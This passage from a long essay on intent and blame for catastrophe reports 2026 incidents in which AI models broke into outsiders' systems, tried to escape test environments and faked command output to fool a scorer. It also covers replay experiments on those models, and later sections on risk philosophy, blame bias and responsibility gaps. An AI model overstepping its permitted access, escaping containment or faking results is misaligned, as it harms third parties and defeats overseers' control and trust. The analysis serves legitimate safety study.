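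In July Anthropic had taken a milder view. It called the incidents closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* repeated this, reporting that Mythos 5 had uploaded its package "believing it was part of a simulation". By the end of August, Anthropic was treating what the models had known as an open question in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September it withdrew its July claim, writing that it should not have described Claude's beliefs so confidently "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Summerfield and colleagues had warned about much the same mistake, but here the unreliable anecdote came from the model itself and made the model look better.

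### Changing the evidence

Anthropic's researchers used resampling to check the models' explanations. They went back to a chosen moment in the record, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue from there many times. If a model attacks a system because it thinks the system is simulated, evidence that the system is real should stop the attack.

Evidence of this kind changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When signs of a real system were added, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45% of replays, roughly the same share as with no edit or with signs of a fake system. Only a flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from using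 its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

The model could recognise evidence that the systems were real. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of output from the incident, the copies classed 79% of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done this for about 1% of its actions. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no operator would read its answer (27% against 13%). When it admitted a small chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in 7%.

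On Dennett's account, "it believes this is a simulation" is a poor description of Mythos 5, because it wrongly predicts that the model will act differently when it sees evidence that the situation is real. "It wants to finish and will ignore anything short of proof" is a better description. But neither predicts the result of another experiment, in which the researchers inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A person who accepts an instruction doesn't usually drop it three steps later. The researchers call this a momentum effect, and a tendency to carry on with whatever is already under way may explain some of the model's conduct better than any desire.

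Opus 4.7 was almost the reverse. When the researchers interrupted it during the attack, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission to be there. Adding the registration record of a long-established business therefore made no difference, and it still acted against the company in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before. But a notice saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The model's belief that it had permission therefore predicts its behaviour well. But it had barely examined this belief. It questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays, and when the researchers asked who exactly had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had.

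The internal research model at least spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before wrongly concluding that it was on a sealed replica, and it reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays. Its decision to stop also seems to have been lucky, because when the researchers replayed it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Yet when they told it beforehand that it could end a broken task without penalty, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. This is close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose, but not an exact match, because the researchers offered a way out of the task and did not guarantee its result. The model had no reason to break in when it had another acceptable way to finish, so the break-in was at most a means.

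These experiments have the controlled comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues found missing elsewhere. But the replays start partway through a run, so a model may just be continuing earlier misbehaviour, and other AI models did much of the grading. The researchers also tried to read Mythos 5's internal activity. At 44 of the 234 points where the model called its surroundings simulated, their tool's description of that activity presented the surroundings as real. But the tool can make things up, and Anthropic treats this result as only weak evidence of hidden doubt.

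### Older and newer models

To compare more models, the researchers built simulated tests in which the only way to complete the task was to go out of bounds. In one, they recreated the hacking exercises and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. In the other, which involved ordinary programming work, they counted attempts to get out of the test environment. The models appear roughly from older to newer:

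| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises. In the hacking exercises, though, they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the difference seems to reflect one unusually bad model more than a steady improvement. Attempts to escape did fall fairly steadily, except in Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks it made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure.

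The remaining 31% and 33% are hard to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing that the situation was simulated, which was true in these tests. An automated examiner was also trying to provoke bad behaviour. A model that attacks only fake targets has no intent to harm anyone, but Mythos 5 had given the same explanation while on the real internet.

The researchers also simulated part of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table carried it out. The researchers then tested a version of Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained on tasks it could cheat at, and it carried out the attack in 38% of runs. Training that rewards high scores even when the model cheats to get them may therefore make a model willing to attack outsiders, although nobody chose that as a goal.

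### Which mental state fits?

In every incident the model broke in deliberately, as a means to its task. Its place on the ladder from purpose down to negligence therefore depends on how aware it was that the system belonged to an outsider who had not agreed to this. If one sets aside the question of consciousness and treats what the models wrote and did as evidence of a state of mind, the closest matches are:

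| Model | Awareness that the target was off limits | Closest mental state |
|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | Raised the possibility in about 1% of its reasoning | Negligence for most of the run |
| Opus 4.7 | Knew the company was real, hardly considered permission | Negligence, possibly recklessness |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real, misjudged the results | Recklessness, until it stopped |
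| Mythos 5 | Noticed signs of reality and explained them away | Recklessness |
| OpenAI's agents | Often wrote that the attack was out of scope | Knowledge |

Mythos 5's conduct is more culpable than Opus 4.7's and harder to prevent, even though Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it knew to be real. Opus 4.7 resembles a dam operator who sees campers on her screen but opens the gate, assuming that since the release is scheduled, someone has arranged for them to leave. Her assumption is careless, but a note on the gate would stop her. Mythos 5 resembles an operator who sees the same campers, tells herself that it must be a drill, and opens the gate without telephoning to check. She has noticed the danger and explained it away, so more evidence of the same kind may not stop her.

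Anthropic calls Opus 4.7 reckless as well. Strictly, recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and the model had hardly considered it. When the researchers asked it for probabilities, its estimates averaged 25% for the possibility that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. A person who put the chance that high and still deleted a customer's account would be reckless. But the model may have formed the estimate only when asked, in which case the estimate was not part of its reasoning during the attack.

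It would be hard to show that Mythos 5 acted with knowledge. It never tested systematically whether the internet was real, but avoiding finding out whether something is true counts as knowing it only when it already seems highly probable. In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% when challenged. It may not have reported these estimates honestly, but it stopped using its original route when the evidence became unambiguous.

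OpenAI's agents are the strongest case for machine intent. METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue. If entering a company's systems without permission is itself a harm, these agents chose a harm as a means to an end, which counts as intent under both Ashton's definition and that of Ward and colleagues. But they did not aim to damage Hugging Face's business or its users. One agent held back from deleting or restarting the company's machines because of the ethical risk, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher because that would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

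These agents' goals also changed. Some risked failing their own tasks to get a result that would be useful to the others, and OpenAI lists the adoption of other agents' goals among the causes of the incident. Anthropic's finding that its models had no goal beyond the task does not apply to a group like this.

When human suspects conceal what they did, it suggests that they knew it was wrong. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which agents had faked the output of a command. The faked outputs it saw were small trials of a method for fooling the scoring program. Agents only rarely seemed to be trying to hide anything from people, but they did not try to warn anyone either. METR says it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and may have missed more sophisticated deception.

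Searle would reject the whole table. If no model is conscious, all of this is as-if intent on his account, and none of the models belongs on the ladder. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning when it discovered the message board, but a model trained on human writing could produce those words whether or not it felt anything. Even if the intent was only as-if, Hugging Face would still have had to shut the intruders out, and a notice forbidding access would still have worked far better on Opus 4.7 than evidence that the company was real.

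## Is deliberate harm the larger danger?

There is a good case for fearing attackers more than accidents, because attackers can choose the target that will do the most harm. Suppose a country has 100 dams. The failure of one, which stands above a city, would kill 10,000 people, and the failure of any other would kill 10. If every dam is equally likely to fail by chance, the average accident kills about 110 people. A saboteur who wants to kill as many people as possible will choose the dam above the city, so his attack is about 90 times as deadly as the average accident.

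An attacker can also defeat safeguards that work well against accidents. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three will fail together only once in a million. Those odds don't apply if somebody deliberately switches off all three. An attacker can also respond to guards at one dam by going to another, as in Brown and Cox's examples.

History gives some support to the view that deliberate harm is the larger danger. The Second World War killed around 70 million people, far more than any industrial accident. But some unintended harm is on the same scale. The World Health Organization attributes nearly 7 million early deaths a year to air pollution, much of it from burning fuel. Over a decade, that is about as many deaths as the war caused. People rarely think of these deaths as a catastrophe because they happen one at a time, from heart and lung disease.

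The argument from aiming also combines two abilities, picking the deadliest dam and getting past defences. Only the first requires the saboteur to want deaths, since he could get past defences just to reach something they protect. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems to get information about a scoring program. A misaligned system might therefore be as hard to contain as a terrorist, but it would have no reason to prefer the dam above a city unless flooding the city would stop people from shutting it down.

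Slow damage such as ozone loss needs neither ability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* treats intent and reach as separate dimensions of a risk. This is sensible because spray cans affected the whole planet without anyone intending it, while most murders are intended but affect only one household.

### Error and terror

The philosopher Émile Torres thought that researchers had studied dangerous technologies closely but neglected the people who might use them. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2016) introduced Torres's work by comparing the problem to having a gun to your head, when you would want to know something about whoever is holding the gun as well as how powerful it is. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) argues that a technology can cause an existential catastrophe only together with a suitable agent, who acts through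 "error or terror".

Torres's list of potential terrorists includes religious groups that hope to bring about the apocalypse, radical environmentalists who think the planet would be better off without people, and solitary killers who hate everyone. Such people exist, but they have rarely had the means. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and a belief in the coming end of the world. It sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, but used a harmless vaccine strain. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people.

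The people who do have the means seldom want the world to end. *Who shapes global risk* points out that an ordinary person cannot influence whether India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war, because very few groups hold such power. Hitler and Stalin killed millions without wanting to destroy humanity. The researcher Luke Kemp therefore studies the few governments and companies that produce most of the danger, whatever their motives, and calls them "Agents of Doom". Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, recommends combining the two approaches.

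The contrast between error and terror comes from *Our Final Hour* (2003), by the astronomer Martin Rees. *Error and Terror* explains that the two differ only in the intentions of the person who causes the event, and that an error could be just as devastating. Rees had already offered a bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020, and Steven Pinker later bet against him. Covid-19 caused far more casualties, but it would count in Rees's favour only if the virus came out of a laboratory, whether by accident or on purpose.

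Torres's pairing of a tool with an agent works well for a bomb or a virus but less well for CFCs, where the agents were millions of people with refrigerators, none of whom did noticeable damage alone.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis covers both kinds of case. According to the hypothesis, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated at some level of technology unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means three features of the present world: governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people have widely different motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of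 the world's population, about 1.2 billion people, or a comparable economic collapse.

Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

| Bostrom's name | What he imagines | Who acts | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Anyone can build a nuclear bomb from simple materials | A few individuals | Mass destruction |
| Safe first strike | A country can destroy its enemy's weapons before the enemy uses them | Powerful states | Safety or victory |
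| Worse global warming | Burning fuel heats the planet far more than it really does | Almost everyone | Heat, transport, profit |
| Surprising strangelets | An experiment has a disastrous effect that nobody foresaw | Scientists | Knowledge |

Only easy nukes require somebody who wants civilisation destroyed. A safe first strike involves a narrower intent. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* gives the example of a Cold War in which neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could have counted on any of its weapons surviving a surprise attack. A leader who struck first would no longer have had to fear being struck. That leader would have intended to kill millions of people, but as a means to safety, and might have preferred a world in which neither side had the option.

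In the other two cases, nobody intends any deaths. One of Bostrom's illustrations, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is a world where a nuclear explosion could have set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated before the first test that this would not happen. If the physics had been different and they had miscalculated, a project meant to win a war would have killed everyone.

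The four cases also need different remedies. To prevent a catastrophe from easy nukes, a government would have to watch almost everybody, because a single person could cause one. Bostrom discusses surveillance on that scale and acknowledges that it could help a tyrant. The same surveillance would do little about worse global warming, where the damaging acts are legal and done in the open, and the remedy is for countries to agree on limits. In a passage Hanson quotes, Bostrom says his main purpose was not to argue that the hypothesis is true. His scheme lists what could go wrong but is little help in judging which kind of technology is more likely to appear.

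### Many people with small chances

A small chance of disaster per person becomes a large one when many people have access to a dangerous technology. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, then:

P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that 10,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster over the next decade. The chance that none of them does is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. With 1,000 people it would be under 10%, and with 30,000 it would be 95%. The calculation is the same whether people would cause the disaster on purpose or by accident, such as by mislabeling a test tube.

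Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, uses a more extreme example. If 500 people each have a "doomsday button" and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident, the chance that somebody presses one within the decade is over 99%.

The formula assumes that one person's disaster is independent of another's, and its result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the only danger is a mistake in a manual that all 10,000 people follow, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the manual contains it. Each person's risk is the same as before, but the chance of any disaster falls to 0.01%. If the manual does contain the mistake, however, there are 10,000 disasters. Deliberate disasters may not be independent either, because malice can spread through propaganda or imitation.

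Suppose that two of the 10,000 people want a disaster and each has a 10% chance of causing one. The chance of at least one successful attack is 19%. The other 9,998 people mean well, but each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster by mistake, so the chance of at least one accidental disaster is again about 63%. It would take ten malicious people to make a successful attack more likely than an accidental disaster. Well-meaning people can therefore be the greater danger when a technology spreads widely, because there are so many more of them.

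Frequency is only half of the comparison, however, because attacks may be worse. In this example, the expected number of errors in a decade is 1 and the expected number of attacks is 0.2. If an error kills 1,000 people on average and an attack kills 10,000, the expected deaths are:

- from errors: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000;
- from attacks: 0.2 × 10,000 = 2,000.

Attacks do twice as much total harm as accidents here, although they are only a fifth as common. The totals would be equal if each attack killed 5,000 people. If attackers could do 90 times as much damage as an average accident, as at the dams, deliberate harm would be by far the larger danger.

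But intent can't make the outcome worse if an accident would already kill everyone. Torres's doomsday button, for example, is equally deadly whether somebody presses it deliberately or by accident. The aiming argument fails for a technology like that, and whichever cause is more common, malice or accident, is the larger danger. The argument is strongest for technologies that usually do modest damage but could do enormous damage if somebody used them to cause harm.

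Figures are scarce, but the history of biological harm suggests that the death toll of a deliberate attack depends heavily on who the attacker is. The influenza pandemic of 1977 killed about 700,000 people by one estimate, and the virus probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Yet the Japanese army, with a state's resources, may have killed hundreds of thousands of people in China with plague, cholera and other diseases in the 1930s and 1940s. On these numbers, error has killed far more people than biological terrorism, but not clearly more than biological warfare.

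### Why intended harm looks bigger

People who compare these dangers by instinct probably overestimate intended harm. Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske gave 80 people a story about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. In one version the investment was a mistake, and in the other he made it on purpose so that they would work harder. The employees lost the same amount either way, but people who thought he had done it on purpose rated the harm 39% higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

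People can use a rating scale to express disapproval as well as to judge damage, so Ames and Fiske also asked for estimates in dollars. In their second experiment, 55 people read about a town that had run short of water, then briefly saw a list of the losses, such as $80 for medical supplies. The true total was $2,862. People who thought nobody had meant to cause the shortage estimated $2,753 on average, while those who thought a man had diverted the river on purpose estimated $5,120, 79% above the true total.

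Accounts differ on what the comparison group read. Scientific American describes an accidental diversion, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes a natural drought. If it was a drought, the experiment compared a human act with a natural event, so some of the difference may not be due to intent. People still exaggerated when they could earn money for accuracy. They also exaggerated when they had a separate space for punitive damages, so they were not just using the total to punish the man.

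Ames and Fiske think that people want to build a case against a wrongdoer. In a later paper, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015), they tested this by letting people choose what to do next. After reading about an intended harm, people more often chose to blame, condemn or punish somebody over other appealing tasks. A second experiment measured how hard, how fast and how long people worked at blaming.

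Replications have had mixed results. In a 2014 study, 300 adults who read the story about the pay cut again rated the intended harm as worse, but intent explained only a small part of the variation in their ratings. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated one finding from the 2015 paper with 723 people, up from 201. The new effect was significantly smaller (P = 0.034) and, judging by their published figures, close to zero. Social scientists betting on the results had put this finding among the 12 most likely to replicate, and 10 of those 12 did. Holzmeister and colleagues caution that a failure to replicate one result does not necessarily mean that others in the same paper would also fail.

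Other experiments have found much larger effects. In *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, the study of lay people, attorneys and judges, intent accounted for about half of the relevant variation in harm ratings. But the accidents and deliberate acts in that study were matched only for the range of harm, so the comparison is less exact than one between two versions of the same story. Good intentions may also make harm look smaller. Participants in *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* rated the harm of an act at 4.49 on average when the person had bad intentions, 2.99 in a control group and 2.32 when the intentions were good. Whether an act is offensive depends partly on intention, so this study is weak evidence about floods and explosions. The finding that people judge intended harm to be greater seems fairly well supported, but the size of the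 effect remains uncertain.

In the example of the 10,000 people, attacks do more harm than errors only if each attack is at least five times as deadly as each error. If people exaggerated deaths from attacks by 79%, as they did the water losses, they would think attacks did more harm once each was about 2.8 times as deadly. Ames and Fiske suggest that policymakers similarly overspend on preventing murder and terrorism, and underspend on global warming and malnutrition.

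Daniel Gilbert also begins with intent when he explains why people worry too little about climate change, but he gives three other reasons. Global warming does not offend people's sense of decency, it seems to threaten the distant future, and it happens too gradually to notice. A terrorist attack differs from global warming in all four ways, so comparing public reactions to the two cannot show how much of the difference comes from intent. An experiment that changes only the motive is better evidence, even if the damage is imaginary.

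People also object to unintended harm. According to *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature*, people in experiments judged human-made hazards more negatively than natural ones with the same outcome. In four experiments by Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin, for instance, people rated an outcome, such as the death of a given number of birds in an oil spill, as worse when humans had caused it than when nature had. They also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power when given identical information about the risks. Nobody in these comparisons intended harm, so people can dislike a technology without thinking that anyone means to do harm with it. An AI accident might alarm them less than an AI attack but more than an earthquake.

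Some of the extra concern about attacks, compared with events like floods, is reasonable because a saboteur who survives may try again. But this doesn't excuse the people who misjudged the water losses, because they only had to add up a list.

### What intent changes for prevention

Intent matters more for choosing safeguards than for counting deaths. Deterrence works by changing people's decisions, so it has little effect on honest mistakes, although the threat of punishment may make people more careful. It is also weak against the people Torres worries about most, because those who want everyone to die, including themselves, have nothing to lose.

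Some limits on access, such as background checks, screen for bad motives but do nothing about clumsiness. Cutting the number of people with access reduces *n* in the formula, which makes both attacks and errors less likely. Testing, isolation and redundancy also help prevent both, provided the attacker cannot get round them.

Take the 10,000 people again, with 1,000 expected deaths from errors and 2,000 from attacks. The effects of the measures below are invented too:

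| Measure | Deaths from errors prevented | Deaths from attacks prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks that catch half of the attackers | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half as many people with access, chosen at random | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Isolation that halves the deaths from any release | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| The same isolation, if attackers get round most of it | 500 | 200 | 700 |

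Background checks would have to catch three-quarters of attackers to match the better version of isolation. But if attackers can get past most of the barriers, even mediocre checks save more lives than isolation does. Someone who plans only for accidents will therefore overrate isolation, but planning only for attacks would overlook 1,000 accidental deaths.

The designers of American nuclear weapons planned for both deliberate misuse and accidents. Many of the weapons have coded locks so that a thief or a rogue officer cannot set them off. A lock does not help if a plane carrying a bomb crashes and the bomb's conventional explosive is set off at a single point, so the designers also had to keep the chance of a significant nuclear explosion in that case below one in a million.

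The break-ins of 2026 call for the same double approach. A closed internet connection would have stopped the Claude models, whether they were careless or had explained away the evidence, but OpenAI's agents found a way through their barrier. If a system searches for gaps, skilled people need to test its barrier by trying hard to break it. This security measure is worth taking even if the system isn't trying to hurt anyone.

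## Can someone be to blame for a catastrophe they did not intend?

Nearly all moral philosophers accept that a person can be to blame for harm she did not intend. They disagree about how much she must have known, whether luck affects blame, and whether a machine's own choices can leave nobody to blame.

### Known side effects

People who say that nobody wants a catastrophe are relying on a real moral distinction, between aiming at a harm and accepting it as a side effect. The best-known account of this distinction is the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic thinkers developed from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* quotes Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, which allows a person to do something with a foreseen bad effect if it meets four conditions:

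- the act is good in itself, or at least neutral;
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- there is a "proportionately grave reason" for permitting the bad effect.

A dam operator sees a camper asleep on the gravel and knows that the surge from opening the gate will kill him. If the dam is about to burst above a town of 5,000 people, she is permitted to open the gate. If she just wants to finish her shift early, she still meets the first three conditions, since she would be delighted if he woke up and walked away. But she fails the fourth, because finishing early does not offset a death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people usually take this condition to mean that the benefit must be large enough to offset the harm.

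In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer added that a person must also try to reduce the harm she foresees, even at some sacrifice to herself. So if the siren works, the operator who is saving the town must sound it first.

Some philosophers reject the doctrine. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon argued that the reasons for and against an act determine whether it is permissible, and that the person's intentions generally do not. But the camper's death is a strong reason against opening the gate whatever the operator intends, so their view doesn't excuse her either.

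Most participants in a famous experiment said that a company chairman had intentionally caused a harm that he foresaw but was not aiming for. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) had some participants read about a chairman who learns that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. He answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much money as he can. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", so their chairman also knew about the side effect and didn't care about it. Knobe reported that 82% of people thought the first chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% thought the second had helped it intentionally.

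Researchers disagree about why people call the harm intentional. *The Knobe Effect*, a review, separates explanations that appeal to people's concept of intentional action from those that do not. Knobe thinks moral judgments help determine what people call intentional. In *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, Machery (2008) suggested that people see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts to get his profit, and that they think costs are incurred intentionally. In one of his stories, a man wants the largest smoothie in the shop and doesn't care that it costs a dollar more. Nearly everyone said he paid the extra dollar intentionally, though no moral issue was involved. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people call the harm intentional because denying that it was intentional would sound like an excuse.

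Whichever explanation is right, in ordinary speech "intentionally" covers people who know about a harm and don't care, so "nobody would do that intentionally" is less reassuring than it sounds. But the chairman was told that the harm would happen, and the experiment does not show what people would think if he had been told only that it might.

### A 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths

Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, an expected loss of 1,000 lives. Its leaders know this, hope no one will die, and go ahead.

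Recklessness requires a substantial risk, but how high the chance must be depends on what could happen and on the reason for taking the risk. Even 1 in 1,000 can be enough. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills half of all patients if this patient would certainly die without it. A man who points a revolver with 1,000 chambers and one bullet at a stranger and pulls the trigger for fun is reckless. He endangers only one person, and the project's expected death toll is a million times higher than his.

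The project could be defended on the ground that it hardly endangers anyone in particular, but that defence would also excuse every other project with the same risk. If the victims could be any of 8 billion people, each person's chance of dying is 1 in 8 million, a risk that people accept in everyday life. Philosophers who compare individual complaints one at a time, instead of adding them up, may take this defence seriously. But if 100 companies each ran such a project, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.5%.

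The American judge Learned Hand proposed a rule in 1947 for deciding how much care people owe each other. Someone is negligent if she omits a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would reduce that probability but not eliminate it, P is the amount of the reduction.

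To apply the rule, someone has to put a price on lives. At $10 million each, roughly what US government agencies use, the project's expected loss is $10 billion. Suppose a round of safety tests costs $2 billion and would cut the chance of disaster to 1 in 4,000. Expected deaths would fall from 1,000 to 250, a benefit of $7.5 billion, so the leaders owe the public these tests. A second round, also costing $2 billion, would only cut the chance further to 1 in 5,000. That would prevent 50 more expected deaths, a benefit of $500 million, so by Hand's rule the leaders may skip it.

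Leaders who skip the first round are negligent under the rule. If they know the figures, they are probably reckless too, even if the project is worth doing overall. A new medicine that should save 5,000 lives is a good reason to run the project, but not to skip tests that would save another 750. The leaders have a defence if the tests would delay the medicine so long that more than 750 patients would die waiting, because those deaths are part of the burden of testing.

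The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of P. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at one in a million would calculate an expected loss of one life, or $10 million, and conclude that she need not spend $2 billion on tests. If the technology is new, there are no statistics to show that she is wrong. The rule also counts a dollar of loss the same whoever bears it, although here the company would pay for the tests and the people killed in a disaster would be strangers.

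### What if they never thought of it?

If the leaders never considered the danger, they are at most negligent, and philosophers disagree about whether negligence by itself deserves blame. Michael Zimmerman, in a 1997 article, and Gideon Rosen, in articles from 2003 and 2004, argue that blame must always trace back to something a person did while knowing it was wrong. In outline:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for being ignorant.
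2. She is to blame for being ignorant only if she is to blame for something earlier that led to it, such as skipping a safety briefing.
3. Either she knew that the earlier act was wrong, or she was ignorant of that too, in which case the argument starts again.
4. So if she is to blame at all, the chain ends with a wrong that she committed knowingly.

Suppose the dam operator doesn't know that campers use the gravel in August. She is to blame for the drowning if she skipped the briefing to go fishing and knew she shouldn't, but not if she missed it because she mixed up the dates.

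This argument applies to more than negligence. In Rosen's version, ignorance includes not knowing that an act is morally wrong. So a leader who knows about the 1 in 1,000 chance but sincerely believes that her project justifies it is not to blame either, unless her belief results from something she did earlier that she knew was wrong. Rosen accepts this and concludes that we can hardly ever be confident that anyone is to blame for anything. By the same reasoning, a terrorist who sincerely believes that his murders are a duty would not be to blame, which is a good reason to suspect one of the premises.

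George Sher argues that people can be to blame even when they don't know they are doing wrong. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A problem inside distracts her, and she forgets the dog until it is too late. She never knowingly does anything wrong, yet most people would blame her. Sher argues that she can be responsible because her lapse comes from the attitudes and traits that make her who she is, and because she had plenty of evidence that the dog was in danger. Defenders of Zimmerman and Rosen can answer that she did not choose those traits and did not know they were affecting her.

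William FitzPatrick proposed a compromise in 2008, arguing that people are to blame for ignorance that comes from vices such as arrogance or laziness if they could reasonably have been expected to do better. A leader who hires only people who agree with her may never notice that she is avoiding criticism, but on this view she is still to blame for what she failed to learn.

This dispute matters less for the best-known AI developers, because they can't claim that the danger never occurred to them. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If they take too large a risk, the more relevant charge is recklessness. Their best defence would be that they thought the risk was justified, perhaps because they expected less careful rivals to take it anyway.

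### Two developers, one disaster

Suppose two developers skip the same test for the same reason, and each runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. One system kills a million people, and the other works perfectly. Almost everyone would blame the first developer far more. But neither developer controlled the outcome, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they can't control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in 1976 under the name "moral luck".

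Zimmerman answers that the unlucky developer is to blame for more things, including a million deaths, but is not a worse person or more to blame. Another answer is that a disaster is evidence of carelessness. Suppose half of all developers are careful and run a 1 in 100,000 risk, while the other half are careless and run a 1 in 1,000 risk. If we know only that a developer's system caused a disaster, the odds are 100 to 1 that the developer was careless. This explains why it is reasonable to suspect an unlucky developer of carelessness, but it cannot justify blaming one developer more than another when we know that both were equally careless.

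If blame depends on the gamble and not on the outcome, then for every developer who causes a disaster this way, about 999 others nobody has heard of are equally guilty. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1989 that punishing people more severely when harm results amounts to a lottery, in which everyone who takes the risk accepts a chance of the heavier penalty. Such a lottery could deter ordinary crimes, but it works less well for catastrophes, because no penalty a person or company could suffer comes close to matching a million deaths. If the disaster is human extinction, nobody will be left to blame anyone, so blame can influence developers only if it comes beforehand.

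### Can a machine leave nobody to blame?

So far the people have chosen to take the risk and the rest has been chance. Some philosophers think that blame becomes harder to assign when a machine makes choices of its own. They call a harm for which nobody is responsible, because of what an autonomous machine did, a responsibility gap. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), made the original argument, which has three steps:

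1. People are responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives.
2. Some machines keep learning while they operate, so nobody can predict or control everything they do.
3. Therefore, neither the maker nor the operator is responsible for some of the things these machines do.

Matthias supports the first premise with the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive and there is a sandstorm, so the vehicle falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible for the loss, so society bears it. For the second premise, Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. A machine that learns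 by trial and error has to make errors, so its maker cannot remove them all in advance.

But the conclusion follows only if responsibility requires foreseeing the particular error. Matthias says in a footnote that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best, is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. Yet someone can be reckless while knowing only a statistic. The dam operator without a screen, for example, doesn't know whether anyone is on the gravel tonight, only that people often camp there in August. A company that knows 3% of its lifts will perform badly can likewise be to blame for installing one in a hospital without a backup. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

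Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, chose a case in which the machine's act looks like a crime. An autonomous military aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame and rejects each one:

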